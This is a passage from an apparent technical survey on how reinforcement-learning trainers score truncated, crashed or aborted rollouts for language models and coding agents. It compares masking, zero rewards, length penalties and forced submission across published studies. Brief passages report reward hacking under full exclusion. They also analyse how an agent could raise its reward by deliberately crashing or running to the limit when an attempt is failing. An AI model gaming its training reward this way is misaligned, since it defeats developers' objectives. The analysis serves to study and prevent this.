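Both masks approach the ordinary update as truncation becomes rare. Let g be the average update without a mask, g_C the average over finished rollouts and g_T the average over truncated ones, all with the same fixed baseline. Since g is a weighted average of the other two,

g_C − g = (1 − P(C)) · (g_C − g_T)

If Γ is an upper limit on the length of any single rollout's contribution, (R − b) · ∇ log π(y), then the two averages on the right can differ by at most 2Γ. This gives the bound

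‖ g_C − g ‖ ≤ 2Γ · (1 − P(C))

The inequality printed in *EasyPPO* omits the "− g", but the accompanying text shows that it is meant to bound the difference between the masked and unmasked updates. That bound is 0.02Γ when 1% of rollouts are truncated and 0.8Γ when 40% are. It depends on the current truncation rate, and full exclusion has no term that keeps that rate low, so a mask that is harmless at the start of a run can become harmful later.

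The proof treats a whole response as one action and assumes that the rollouts come from exactly the model being updated. It ignores clipping and any penalty for drifting away from a reference model. It also assumes an accurate baseline, but a GRPO group mean is only an estimate of the true average and includes the reward of the response being compared with it. Without division by the standard deviation, using the group mean changes the size of the average update for a prompt but not its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the formulas only approximate.

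### Skywork's three-way comparison

He et al. compared all three treatments while developing Skywork-OR1. They were initially concerned about unmasked training. When the first stage of training began for their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, about 40% of responses hit the 8K limit. Overall accuracy on the training problems rose over the first 100 steps, but accuracy among finished responses fell sharply. Most of the early gain came from responses getting short enough to finish, and the finished answers began to improve only after that.

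Part of the fall may come from a change in which responses finish. When responses get shorter, attempts at hard problems that would previously have hit the limit now finish, and many of them will be wrong. Still, the pattern suggested that a mask might redirect training from shortening responses to improving answers.

To test this, the team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an existing reasoning model, with an 8K limit and 16 responses per prompt. They called full exclusion "Adv-Mask-Before" because it removes truncated responses before computing the group's advantages, and loss-only masking "Adv-Mask-After" because it removes them afterward.

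| Treatment | Truncation rate | Overall training accuracy | Accuracy among finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as 0, no mask | Fell | Rose | Fell sharply in the early steps |
| Loss-only masking | Between the other two | Rose | Fell sharply in the early steps |
| Full exclusion | Rose steadily | Fell | Rose |

The results fit the derivation well. Full exclusion raised accuracy among finished responses, the quantity it optimises, but the model finished less often and solved fewer problems overall. He and colleagues say this appears to be a form of reward hacking, meaning that the model improved its score without doing what the developers wanted. The derivation suggests a simpler explanation, that the mask changed the objective and training improved the new one.

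The team also evaluated the models on AIME 2024 with up to 32K tokens, because the earlier test may have been unfair to masking if long reasoning pays off once the model has room to finish it. Responses rarely hit this limit, and all three treatments reached the same accuracy. Neither mask preserved any measurable ability that the unmasked run lost, and the unmasked model used fewer tokens.

In another comparison at a 32K evaluation limit, the checkpoint trained at 8K without the mask had about the same AIME 2024 accuracy as the original distilled model, but its average response fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. When the team raised the training limit in later stages, responses grew longer again and accuracy improved. This partly answers the objection about mismatched limits, because a model that had learned to be brief at 8K could still learn to write longer responses later. The team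 left the mask out of its final recipe.

NVIDIA's AceReason team, by contrast, found masking helpful at 8K, so the result may not hold for every model and dataset. Skywork's test is still more informative about the baseline because it separates the two kinds of masking.

### Losing data to the mask

He et al. give another possible reason why full exclusion brought no gain at 32K. As more responses hit the limit, fewer were left to learn from, so the effective batch shrank.

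In a more extreme case, Verma turned on Hugging Face's `mask_truncated_completions` setting for a run in which many good responses exceeded the length limit. The mask discarded most of the batch and the reward went flat, but the cause was not visible in the loss. His remedy was to raise the limit so that good responses could finish, and he advises developers to monitor what fraction of the batch each filter removes. This is one practitioner's small-scale report, and it supports raising the limit more directly than it supports scoring truncated responses as 0.

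Verma attributes the stall to groups having too few unmasked responses for their rewards to differ. That happens under full exclusion, but in the 2026 copy of Hugging Face's trainer, masked responses still count in the group mean, so a correct response would keep a positive advantage even if it were the only one left unmasked. If Verma's version worked the same way, the stall more likely happened because few responses still contributed a gradient.

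### The same choice with a learned critic

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar comparison with PPO, which uses a separate value function, or *critic*, to predict the final reward from the prompt and the response so far. The language model being trained is called the *actor*. In their setup, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point.

The critic plays a similar role to the group mean. Filtering unfinished rollouts out of both the actor's and the critic's training makes the critic predict E[R | C], which corresponds to full exclusion. If the mask applies only to the actor, the critic still trains on every rollout and predicts E[R], as in loss-only masking.

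The two baselines still behave differently. GRPO computes a new group mean from a few responses to each prompt and applies it to every token. A critic is trained on earlier batches, so it can be out of date or wrong, and its errors can destabilise the actor. It also makes a new prediction at each token. Late in a rambling response, a critic whose training included truncated rollouts can predict a low reward, whereas one trained only on finished rollouts predicts the average reward of continuations that finish. Zhou and colleagues point out that the exact identity for E[R | C] need not hold when training works token by token like this.

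Their main filtering test used Qwen3.5-9B and 200 open-ended coding problems in the style of FrontierCS, a benchmark that gives graded scores. They first fine-tuned the model on 347 solutions from DeepSeek-V3.1. They then ran reinforcement learning using batches of 512 rollouts with a limit of 32,768 tokens, training only the critic for the first 30 steps.

With both the actor and the critic filtered, the reward among finished rollouts improved, but the truncation rate approached 1, so the reward over all rollouts stayed low. Without any filter, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the actor gave the highest overall reward and the steadiest run of the three, but truncation jumped and the reward dropped near step 160.

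The team repeated the comparison on mathematics with Qwen3.5-9B-Base and an 8,192-token limit. Filtering truncated rollouts from both actor and critic training again increased truncation, and scores fell on both the training problems and AIME 2024. Actor-only filtering did about as well as the unfiltered run at first and then collapsed. Full exclusion has therefore failed on two kinds of task with a critic, and in Skywork's experiment, which used a group mean instead.

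It is less clear whether to keep the mask on the actor. The table below gives each method's best validation score during training, on a scale of 0 to 100. In the Search-R1 task, the model answers questions using a search engine, and the score is an average over seven datasets.

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no mask | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, mask on the actor only | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
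| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

The actor-only mask scored more than three points below plain PPO on mathematics but higher on the other two tasks. These are peak scores, so they don't reflect later declines. On Search-R1, for example, both versions of PPO fell to nearly zero on all seven datasets after peaking.

The complete EasyPPO method combines the actor-only mask with two changes to the critic. One gives less weight to prompts whose rewards vary widely, so they do not dominate the critic's updates. The other splits each batch into smaller critic updates, which limits how many rollouts a single outlier can affect. EasyPPO did not collapse on any of the three tasks. In another test on FrontierCS with three runs per method, two runs with only the actor mask collapsed and none of the EasyPPO runs did.

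These results support keeping truncated rollouts in the baseline. They don't show whether the actor should also learn from them, because none of the comparisons combines the improved critic with an unmasked actor. Critic noise may have caused the collapses in the unfiltered FrontierCS runs. If so, a better critic might have made the mask unnecessary.

### What a zero score costs

The best results for scoring truncation as a failure come from work on shortening responses. In the NVIDIA study *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave zero reward to every response over a fixed length limit and used no other length penalty. Their final training recipe cut the average response length of DeepSeek-R1-7B by more than 70% without losing accuracy. Earlier attempts with the same penalty had lost accuracy, which *DLER* attributes to how they computed model updates from the zero rewards.

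They found that truncation makes advantages noisier. Before any training, they sampled 16 responses to each of 512 questions and measured the variance of the advantages, which was 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. Under plain GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 then fell throughout training as responses became shorter.

GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to a lone success. If a tight limit cuts off most responses to a question, one that happens to finish correctly can have a very large effect. Liu and colleagues instead divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points higher than with GRPO at a similar response length.

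A score of 0 also gives no information when every response in a group gets it, because every advantage is then zero. At the start of training, this happened on nearly half of the prompts, mostly because all 16 responses ran over the limit. These groups did not train the model to finish. Later, on close to 40% of prompts, every response was short and correct. The easy prompts favored short responses so strongly that the length settled at about 2,000 tokens, even though the limit was 4,000.

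The team used dynamic sampling, as in DAPO, to replace both kinds of prompt. With this change, responses first became much shorter and then grew again to use the available space. The team also raised the upper clipping limit, because it was suppressing rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often mark a change in the line of reasoning. A zero score for truncation can therefore work, but here it needed changes to normalisation, clipping and prompt selection. The goal was also to produce shorter answers, so a length limit was part of the intended objective, which may not be true for a model meant to reason at length.

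The stopping rule affects how often a rollout that would have succeeded gets zero reward. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* cites ESPO, a method that marks a stopped trajectory with an explicit failure state. The reported rate of stopping trajectories that would have succeeded was 2.7%. That error is small enough to accept, but the figure applies only to ESPO's own stops. A fixed token limit could cut off many more good responses, especially early in training.

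Some developers score truncated responses lower than wrong answers. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives −1 to any response over the maximum length, treating it as a more serious failure than an incorrect one. This restores a training signal in groups with no correct answers. Suppose a group has four wrong answers, which score 0, and four truncated responses. If truncated responses also score 0, every advantage is 0. If they score −1, the mean is −0.5, so each truncated response has an advantage of −0.5 and each wrong answer has an advantage of +0.5. The update teaches the model to finish, but it also makes the four wrong answers more likely.

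## The case for graded rewards and forced submissions

A mask and a score of 0 both treat all truncated rollouts alike. A response that needed twenty more tokens is treated the same as one that repeated a phrase until the limit, and a coding agent that had already fixed the bug is treated the same as one that never found it. Some developers therefore keep truncated rollouts in training and vary the reward based on the length of the response or the quality of the work done before the cutoff.

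### A penalty that grows with length

*Soft overlong punishment*, from *DAPO*, adds a length penalty to the paper's usual correctness reward of +1 or −1. For a response of |y| tokens, the penalty is

R_length(y) = 0, if |y| ≤ L_max − L_cache

R_length(y) = ((L_max − L_cache) − |y|) / L_cache, if L_max − L_cache < |y| ≤ L_max

R_length(y) = −1, if |y| > L_max

Here L_max is the hard limit and L_cache is the width of a punishment interval just below it. The DAPO team set L_max to 20,480 tokens and L_cache to 4,096, so the penalty starts after 16,384 tokens. A response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the interval, and its penalty is

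(16,384 − 18,432) / 4,096 = −0.5

| Response length | Penalty | Total if correct | Total if wrong or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 tokens or fewer | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 17,408 tokens | −0.25 | +0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 tokens | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 tokens | −1 | 0 | −2 |

On this scale, a correct answer of any length scores higher than any wrong one. The drop in reward at the cutoff is still two points, as it was without the penalty. A correct response that finishes just inside the limit scores about 0, and the same reasoning cut off just before its answer scores −2. But responses now lose reward as they approach the limit, which gives the model a reason to stay away from it.

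The penalty also can't rank responses that all hit the limit, because each gets −1. *DLER* found that all 16 responses to many prompts overran. A penalty like this would have added information for those prompts only if some of the responses had finished inside the interval.

Below the interval, length has no effect on the reward, so under DAPO's settings a 2,000-token answer scores the same as a 16,000-token one. *FLOORA* (2026), which describes a language model for architectural design, uses the same formula through Hugging Face's TRL library and notes that the formula does not reward shorter completions.

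In DAPO's ablation, adding the punishment raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38% to 41%, or about one exam problem.

He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, found no such benefit. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Every run used DAPO's dynamic sampling and its higher clipping limit. With DAPO's loss average, they compared overlong filtering, soft punishment and a baseline without either, and reported that neither technique was effective. Filtering gave the longest responses, probably because overlong responses carried no penalty once masked. Soft punishment gave the shortest, which the researchers say limited exploration and performance.

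The study's version of the punishment was much harsher than DAPO's. The experiments used a default limit of 3,072 tokens and a punishment interval 2,048 tokens wide. If the interval ended at the limit, the penalty began at 1,024 tokens, a third of the limit, whereas DAPO's begins at 80%. The result is therefore a warning about wide intervals, based on one puzzle and one small model. The study also trained models on mathematics but did not repeat this comparison there.

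The method that did help in *VL Norm* changes how much each response counts and leaves the reward unchanged. The variance of a response's gradient is roughly proportional to the response's length, so the trainer weights each gradient by the inverse of that length and then rescales the weights to a fixed total. A 3,000-token response gets a third of the weight of a 1,000-token one. In the same CountDown setting, this raised DAPO's accuracy from 86.6% to about 91%. Some of the problems that developers attribute to their scoring of long responses may therefore come from the way the trainer averages gradients.

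### Forced submission in SWE-Master

A length penalty doesn't depend on what the model had achieved by the cutoff. For a coding agent, the trainer can measure this by running the tests on the repository, which contains every edit made so far. *Forced submission* means grading whatever work exists when the budget runs out as if the agent had submitted it.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) adopted it in *SWE-Master* after a problem early in training. Their agent started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and first learned to imitate successful episodes from two stronger models. It then trained by reinforcement learning on real software issues, with limits of 150 turns, 5,400 seconds and 108K tokens. A patch received a reward of 1 if it passed every test, including tests that existing features still worked, and 0 otherwise.

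At first, the agent sometimes kept writing tests and revising its code without submitting. About 20% of episodes ran out of budget and scored 0. When the researchers tested the patches from these episodes, about 24.3% of them, or roughly 5% of all episodes, had already resolved the issue. They attribute the failure to submit mainly to a lack of confidence, which led the agent to check its work repeatedly, and to tests so strict that the agent's own fix could not pass them.

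This differs from q, the share of truncated rollouts that would have ended correctly with more room, because with more turns some of the other agents might have found a fix, and some agents with a working patch might have broken it. But it directly measures finished work that a score of 0 penalises and a mask drops from the loss.

The reward depends on the termination reason s. If r is the test result, 0 or 1, then

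R = r, if s is a voluntary submission

R = α · r, if s is a timeout, the turn limit or the token limit

R = 0, if s is a container failure

with α set to 0.5. A separate loss mask M decides whether the episode contributes to the update:

M = 0, if s is a container failure or a server error

M = 1, otherwise

The mask remains only for failures unrelated to the model's behaviour, and every episode that exhausts its budget contributes to training. Song and colleagues write that they exclude container failures from both the reward computation and the update, which would be full exclusion. But in their equations, the baseline averages over all the other episodes in the group and the objective has no mask, so it is unclear how a failed container affects the other episodes.

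Half credit can encourage or discourage an overrun, depending on the rewards of the other episodes in the group. SWE-Master samples four episodes per issue, and each episode's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. Suppose two episodes end in a submission and two run out of budget, and one patch in each pair works.

| Episode | Patch passes? | Advantage if truncation scores 0 | Advantage with half credit |
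|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Yes | +1.00 | +0.83 |
| Ran out of budget | Yes | −0.33 | +0.17 |
| Submitted | No | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| Ran out of budget | No | −0.33 | −0.50 |

Half credit turns the unsubmitted fix from a negative example into a weakly positive one. But if the other three agents had all submitted working patches, the same episode would have an advantage of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Training makes an unsubmitted fix more likely only when the other episodes' rewards average less than 0.5. The trainer therefore reinforces any working patch, submitted or not, on issues the agent rarely solves, and penalizes failing to submit on issues it usually solves.

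The other three quarters of truncated episodes still get a reward of 0 after forced submission. Out of 100 early episodes, about five would get half credit and 15 would count as failures. SWE-Master therefore treats most truncated episodes as the opponents of masking recommend.

Half credit also risks rewarding an agent that happens to produce a correct patch without recognising it, which DeepSWE's developers wanted to avoid. Under forced submission, such an episode would earn 0.5 if the tests still passed at the end. The 24.3% figure does not distinguish agents that were overcautious about a good fix from agents that did not know they had one.

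### The comparison with DeepSWE's mask

Song and colleagues also trained their fine-tuned model with DeepSWE's approach, giving truncated episodes a reward of 0 and masking their loss. The reward fell continuously and training collapsed. With forced submission and half credit, the reward rose steadily and episodes grew longer.

DeepSWE's developers had reported that the mask protected against collapse. Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the starting point and the data. DeepSWE trained with reinforcement learning alone on a relatively simple set of tasks, while SWE-Master began reinforcement learning after extensive imitation training on long and varied episodes. The base models also differed. No experiment varies these factors one at a time, so the explanation is a plausible guess.

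The comparison in SWE-Master uses the same starting model but changes several things at once. Removing the mask lets unsuccessful overruns count against the agent, while forced submission identifies the patches that work and the multiplier gives them half credit. The improvement could come mostly from penalising the 15 failures or mostly from crediting the five successes. A run that removed the mask and scored every truncated episode as 0 would help separate these effects. Song and colleagues report that giving truncated episodes zero reward led to falling reward and eventual collapse, but they later describe the same training curve they cite for this as rising consistently in the finished system.

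The two reward curves are also on slightly different scales, because an unsubmitted fix adds 0.5 to one and nothing to the other. At the early truncation rate, this would raise the average reward by about 0.024 even if the agents behaved identically. That is too small to explain a collapse, but it makes small gaps between the curves hard to interpret.

The finished agent resolved 61.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, up from 57.8% before reinforcement learning. A 4-billion-parameter version improved from 27.6% to 33.4%. These gains come from the whole reinforcement-learning stage, and the study reports no benchmark score for the masked run.

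### Telling the agent its budget

An agent can learn more easily from a penalty for running out of budget if it knows how much budget is left. In SWE-Master, the environment adds a notice to its response after every turn, giving the current step number, the maximum and the number remaining. The agent can then plan around the limit and submit before reaching it.

If the current patch has a probability p of passing, submitting it earns p on average, while letting the budget run out on the same patch earns p/2 because of the half credit. An agent that knows from the notice that its last turn is coming should therefore always submit. But the notice covers only turns, so the agent gets no direct warning before it hits the time or token limit.

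After reinforcement learning, the agent's episodes in evaluation averaged about 111 turns, up from about 94, and the most common length was between 120 and 140 turns out of a possible 150. Song and colleagues interpret this as more active debugging. An agent that can see the limit and loses nothing by submitting just before it would also be expected to run longer. They did not train a version without the notices, so the notices' effect is unknown.

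*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) extends the idea. The text the agent sees includes both the initial budget and the remaining balance, and the trainer subtracts what each turn actually uses. Most of the paper's methods let the balance fall below zero, so an agent can exceed its budget, finish the task and learn from the result, possibly with a penalty. This soft budget avoids some truncation but requires more computation.

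### Separate penalties in Long-MDR

SWE-Master applies one multiplier to every exhausted budget, whatever the agent was doing when it ran out. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, penalise particular behaviours instead. Their agent answers research questions about images by searching the web, with a context of 128K tokens and up to 75 turns of tool use. A language model compares the final answer with a reference and gives a score a between 0 and 1, so an answer that gets half of a list right can earn partial credit. The reward is

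r = z · max(0, a − 0.10 · (idle + cap + loop + repeat) + 0.10 · unforced)

Each named term is 1 if the condition applies and 0 if it does not:

- *idle*: the agent failed after using fewer than three tools.
- *cap*: a reasoning turn used up its token allowance without producing a tool call or a correct final answer.
- *loop*: the agent kept repeating stock phrases that indicate stalled reasoning.
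- *repeat*: the agent issued the same search again, or a nearly identical one.
- *unforced*: the answer was fully correct and the environment never had to instruct the agent to use a tool.

The multiplier z is 0 if the agent made more than one tool call in any round, and 1 otherwise. The idle, cap and loop penalties apply only to unsuccessful episodes, so an agent that struggles for a long time but reaches the right answer does not lose reward for it. Repeated searches reduce the reward by 0.10 even when the answer is right.

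Suppose an unsuccessful episode earns 0.5 for a partly correct answer but loses 0.2 because one turn hit its token cap and the agent fell into a loop. Its reward is 0.3. If the answer had earned nothing, the reward would be 0 with or without the penalties, because the formula has a floor at zero. A looping agent with no answer therefore gets the same reward as one that searched sensibly and got the answer wrong. Tai and colleagues chose the floor so that an episode scored 0 for forbidden parallel tool calls could never outrank a valid one.

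The cap penalty applies to single turns, and the formula has no term for using up all the tool turns. Tai and colleagues address that problem by raising the turn limit during training, from 25 for the first five steps to 50 for the next ten and 75 after that. They argue that early in training, a weak agent mostly uses extra turns to extend searches that have already gone wrong. In their data, incorrect episodes used more tool calls on average than correct ones at every step.

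There is little evidence for the individual penalties. Tai and colleagues do not remove them one at a time, and their training recipe also includes guidance from a stronger model and a restart from an earlier checkpoint. *Long-MDR* shows that a reward can distinguish behaviours that a single truncation score treats the same, but it does not show how much this improves accuracy.

### What the trainer needs to be able to grade

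Forced submission works only if unfinished work can be graded meaningfully. A repository usually can be, but a mathematical response that stops before its answer cannot, unless a separate grader can judge the partial reasoning. Even a repository's grade can be misleading if the budget runs out in the middle of an edit, because a nearly finished fix may fail every test.

A single training run can score episodes that exceed their budget differently depending on the task. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains one agent on software repair, feature development, terminal work and office tasks such as handling email and calendars. When the agent exceeds its budget on one of the first three, the trainer checks the current patch or system state and multiplies the result by 0.8. This discount is milder than SWE-Master's. A fully successful overrun scores 0.8, so training makes it more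 likely whenever the other valid episodes in its group average less than that. On office tasks, an overrun scores 0 and still counts in training. Zhang and colleagues reason that these tasks seldom need long interaction, so an overrun may come from repeated tool calls or invalid output. They do not test 0.8 against other values.

Early in the same project's training, a language model graded the office tasks and penalised invalid tool use too lightly, which contributed to repeated collapses in the reward. The team tightened the checks, shortened the budgets and ended an episode with a score of 0 as soon as the agent made a malformed call. Training was then stable for the next 100 steps, though the team made all three changes at once.

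Developers also have to decide whether to grade work the agent never submitted. In the coding setup of *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), one tool writes the agent's changes to a patch file, but the agent must submit them with a separate command before they are scored. An episode can therefore run out of turns with a complete but unsubmitted patch on disk. Grading that patch would recover working fixes like those SWE-Master found, but it would also do less to teach the agent to decide when it is done.

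Some tasks have to be judged on the whole episode. *RUBAS* (2026) trains agents to behave safely by scoring each episode against a rubric, and treats truncated episodes as too incomplete to score reliably. An agent that has not yet done anything harmful might have done so on the next turn. *RUBAS* therefore gives every truncated episode a fixed penalty of −0.5 instead of a partial grade.

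## Cuts the model did not cause: crashes, scheduler aborts and resumed rollouts

Penalising an unfinished episode makes sense when the model used up the budget, but less so when a server failed or a scheduler cancelled the episode to start the next update. Many developers exclude rollouts cut short by such outside causes from training entirely. Whether this is safe depends on whether the cut was related to how the rollout was going.

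### Independent and correlated cuts

Suppose rollout y survives to be used in training with probability k(y). The average reward among the survivors is

E[R | kept] = E[R] + Cov(R, k) / E[k]

where Cov(R, k) is the covariance between reward and survival. The covariance is zero if every rollout has the same chance of surviving, and positive if successful rollouts survive more often. The formula also holds with R replaced by each rollout's contribution to the gradient, so an independent cut leaves the average update unchanged, while a correlated one generally shifts it.

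In this example, 600 of 1,000 rollouts are short, and 70% of those are correct. The other 400 are long, and 40% of those are correct. The table compares random crashes that remove 5% of all rollouts with a scheduler that cancels the slowest 100. The comparison assumes that those 100 would have been correct as often as the other long rollouts.

| | Short rollouts (correct) | Long rollouts (correct) | Overall accuracy |
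|---|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 600 (420) | 400 (160) | 58% |
| After random crashes | 570 (399) | 380 (152) | 58% |
| After the scheduler's cut | 600 (420) | 300 (120) | 60% |

The crashes make estimates about 2.6% noisier and do no other harm. The scheduler raises measured accuracy by two points without changing the model, and reduces the share of long rollouts from 40% to 33%.

Failures that occur at random times are still more likely to interrupt longer rollouts. If a machine has a 1% chance of failing in any given minute, failures will interrupt about 10% of ten-minute rollouts and 45% of hour-long ones.

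### Crashes and their causes

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a crash according to what caused it. They trained Qwen3-14B to operate simulated apps by writing Python code, with 32 rollouts per task. An episode scores 0 if the agent caused it to end, for example by writing an infinite loop or exhausting its own memory. If the server classifies the fault as its own, for instance because another episode on the same machine used up the memory, the trainer excludes the episode fully, dropping it before computing the group's mean and standard deviation. SWE-Master's mask for container failures is also meant to keep outside faults from counting against the model.

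Scoring server crashes as 0 would do the most damage on tasks the agent has mastered. If 31 of 32 episodes succeed and a server crash ends the other, dividing by the standard deviation gives the crashed episode an advantage of about −5.6, although the agent did nothing wrong. If the crashed episode is excluded, every advantage is 0. If 1% of episodes crashed at random, more than a quarter of groups this size would contain at least one crash. The errors from these crashes would tend to cancel over many updates, but they could make up much of the remaining signal late in training, when nearly every real episode succeeds.

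If the trainer also excluded crashes that the agent caused, the agent could raise its average reward over completed rollouts by crashing when an attempt was failing, just as it can by running to the token limit.

The rule depends on the server attributing failures correctly, and Pu and colleagues call its method a heuristic. If the server records a crash the agent provoked as a server fault, the trainer drops a real failure and the group's results look too good. If it records a server fault as the agent's, the episode scores 0 for a failure the agent did not cause. The team did not record how many episodes it excluded. Before the team stabilised the server, similar runs had levelled off at around 47% of tasks completed, and comparable recipes reached 73–74% afterwards. Pu and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement came from fewer false failures and how much from fewer lost episodes.

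Their software-repair runs use a cruder rule that scores a crash, a timeout, a missing patch or a patch that won't apply at −0.2, lower than the 0 for a patch that fails its tests. The stated rule makes no exception for crashes the server caused.

Timeouts are harder to attribute than crashes, because either the agent or the machine may have caused them. *ClawGym II* (2026), which trains agents in remote sandboxes, lists execution timeouts among the failures unrelated to the model. It excludes episodes with explicit sandbox errors, such as a failed start, from both the advantage estimate and the update. *Tmax* (2026), a study of agents that work in a terminal, found that one commercial sandbox service often installed software faster than the study's own machines, which led to fewer timeouts.

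Even independent faults hurt training if they are frequent. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which tool calls failed at random and returned an error message during training, but not in the final test. Low failure rates did little harm, but performance clearly fell at 10%. In an episode with ten tool calls, a 10% failure rate means a 65% chance of at least one error, so the agent would see the reward for an undisturbed attempt in only about a third of such episodes.

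### The same distinction in evaluation

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, divides failures in a similar way when it reports scores on DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark of 113 software tasks (not the agent of the same name that Together AI trained). It counts agent timeouts and context-window failures as failures, but excludes provider and infrastructure errors from scoring.

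*Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of the Terminal-Bench benchmark, also removes infrastructure errors, but grades timed-out attempts on the state the agent left. Of the timed-out attempts, 11.8% pass, whereas Epoch's rule would count them all as failures.

The removed errors made up roughly 27% of all trials, enough to matter if they were correlated with difficulty. Suppose 40 of the 73 remaining trials in every 100 pass, for a reported score of 55%. The score over all 100 could be anywhere from 40% to 67%, depending on how many of the missing trials would have passed.

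### Schedulers that drop the slowest rollouts

Schedulers are often designed to abort long rollouts more than short ones. *Heddle* (2026) profiled agent training in which the slowest rollout took more than four times as long as the median. Waiting for the slowest rollouts leaves hardware idle, so some systems start more rollouts than they need and cancel the rest once enough have finished. *StaleFlow* (2026), a paper on training infrastructure, says this approach "naturally filters out long-tail trajectories".

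*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a 122-billion-parameter terminal agent with a scheduler that launches 560 attempts for a batch of 512 and cancels the slowest. A filter removes the cancelled attempts from training. In one measured step, the scheduler cancelled 48 of 561 attempts (8.6%), and these were concentrated in the hardest families of tasks. Shuffling the task order doesn't prevent this, because the selection happens when attempts finish.

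The agent's reward counts passing tests so that partial progress on hard tasks earns something. Cancelling slow attempts partly defeats that purpose, because they never reach the tests. Many of the agent's remaining failures in evaluation are also long episodes that run for hundreds of turns and time out. Yang and colleagues did not train a version that kept the slow attempts, so the effect on the final agent is unknown.

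Training reward is a poor guide to whether this kind of filtering does harm. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) examines a filter that preferentially rejects the stalest rollouts, those generated with the most outdated weights. Late in training, the filtered run had a higher reward than an ordinary synchronous run with otherwise identical settings. But in a separate test with a fixed model, prompts with lower accuracy tended to produce the stalest rollouts, so the reward may have been higher partly because the filter removed harder problems.

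The same caution applies to *TAILROLL* (2026), which stops slow rollouts only when their group already has enough finished ones. On a set of competition problems, runs with these stops capped at 2% and 5% reached training rewards of 0.830 and 0.823, compared with 0.779 without the stops, and cut rollout time by 19–25%. Each setting was run once. Stopping rollouts more aggressively lowered the reward. According to the paper, this is consistent with losing long rollouts that still carried useful signal.

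A scheduler can drop whole prompts or individual responses. Dropping a slow prompt shifts the training mix toward easier problems but leaves the comparison among responses to each remaining prompt fair. Dropping the slowest responses to a prompt also distorts that comparison. Response length seems to vary mostly between prompts. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens across a batch, but typically less than 1,500 within one prompt under GRPO and less than 2,400 under DAPO.

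*RollPacker* (2025) keeps the slow prompts by postponing them. In most rounds, the system launches 25% more prompts than it needs and moves the unfinished ones to a queue. When the queue is full, the system runs a long round in which every response can finish. However, the ordinary rounds also launch 25% more responses per prompt than needed. For a group of eight, the system starts ten responses and drops the slowest two, so some length bias remains within each group.

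### Pausing and resuming a rollout

A system can also pause a slow rollout and finish it later, a technique called *partial rollout*. It works as follows:

1. The system starts more rollouts than the next update needs, or keeps generating while the trainer works.
2. It interrupts the unfinished rollouts when enough others have finished or when new weights arrive. Tong, Li and Sheng (2026), in *[WIP] Partial Rollout vs Consistent Rollout in LLM RL*, attribute the first trigger to Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model, and the second to AReaL, a training system.
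3. It saves the text generated so far.
4. It loads the new weights and continues each rollout from the saved text.
5. When a rollout finishes, the trainer scores it as a whole, although different versions of the model wrote different parts.

The *key-value cache* complicates step 4. It stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens while a model generates text, and new weights make these results out of date. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how AReaL discards the old cache and recomputes it. Tong and colleagues estimate that the total computation needed to recompute attention grows with the cube of the context length, because longer rollouts are interrupted more times and the model must reprocess more text each time.

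*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reuses the saved cache under the new weights instead of recomputing it. According to Tong and colleagues, the next tokens then come from a hybrid of the old and new models, whose probabilities are hard to describe. A third option is to let each rollout finish under the weights it started with, which keeps it consistent but means more of its tokens come from outdated weights.

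Saving progress also matters when a scheduler takes hardware away in the middle of a rollout. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system that logs every token as the model generates it, so that an interrupted response can continue from the same point. The report argues that starting again would be "mathematically incorrect" because short responses are more likely to finish before an interruption. Suppose half the responses to a prompt take ten minutes and half take an hour, with the 1% chance of interruption per minute used earlier. If the system draws a new response after every interruption, 62% of the finished responses will be short instead of 50%. Regenerating with the same random seed would avoid this bias if the software were fully deterministic, but it would repeat the work.

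The log also saves time. *RLBoost* (2025) reports a test in which three of six machines disappeared during a training step. Moving the partial responses to other machines, instead of starting again, reduced the added delay by 33% when the machines disappeared 100 seconds into the step and by 76% when they disappeared at 200 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues tested partial rollouts for mathematics with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Their system requests 512 responses, stops when 256 have finished, and resumes the rest in the next step. It holds each prompt back until all eight of its responses are complete, so the group comparison doesn't favour short responses. About 40% of the tokens in a typical step came from older weights, though no rollout used more than five versions of the model.

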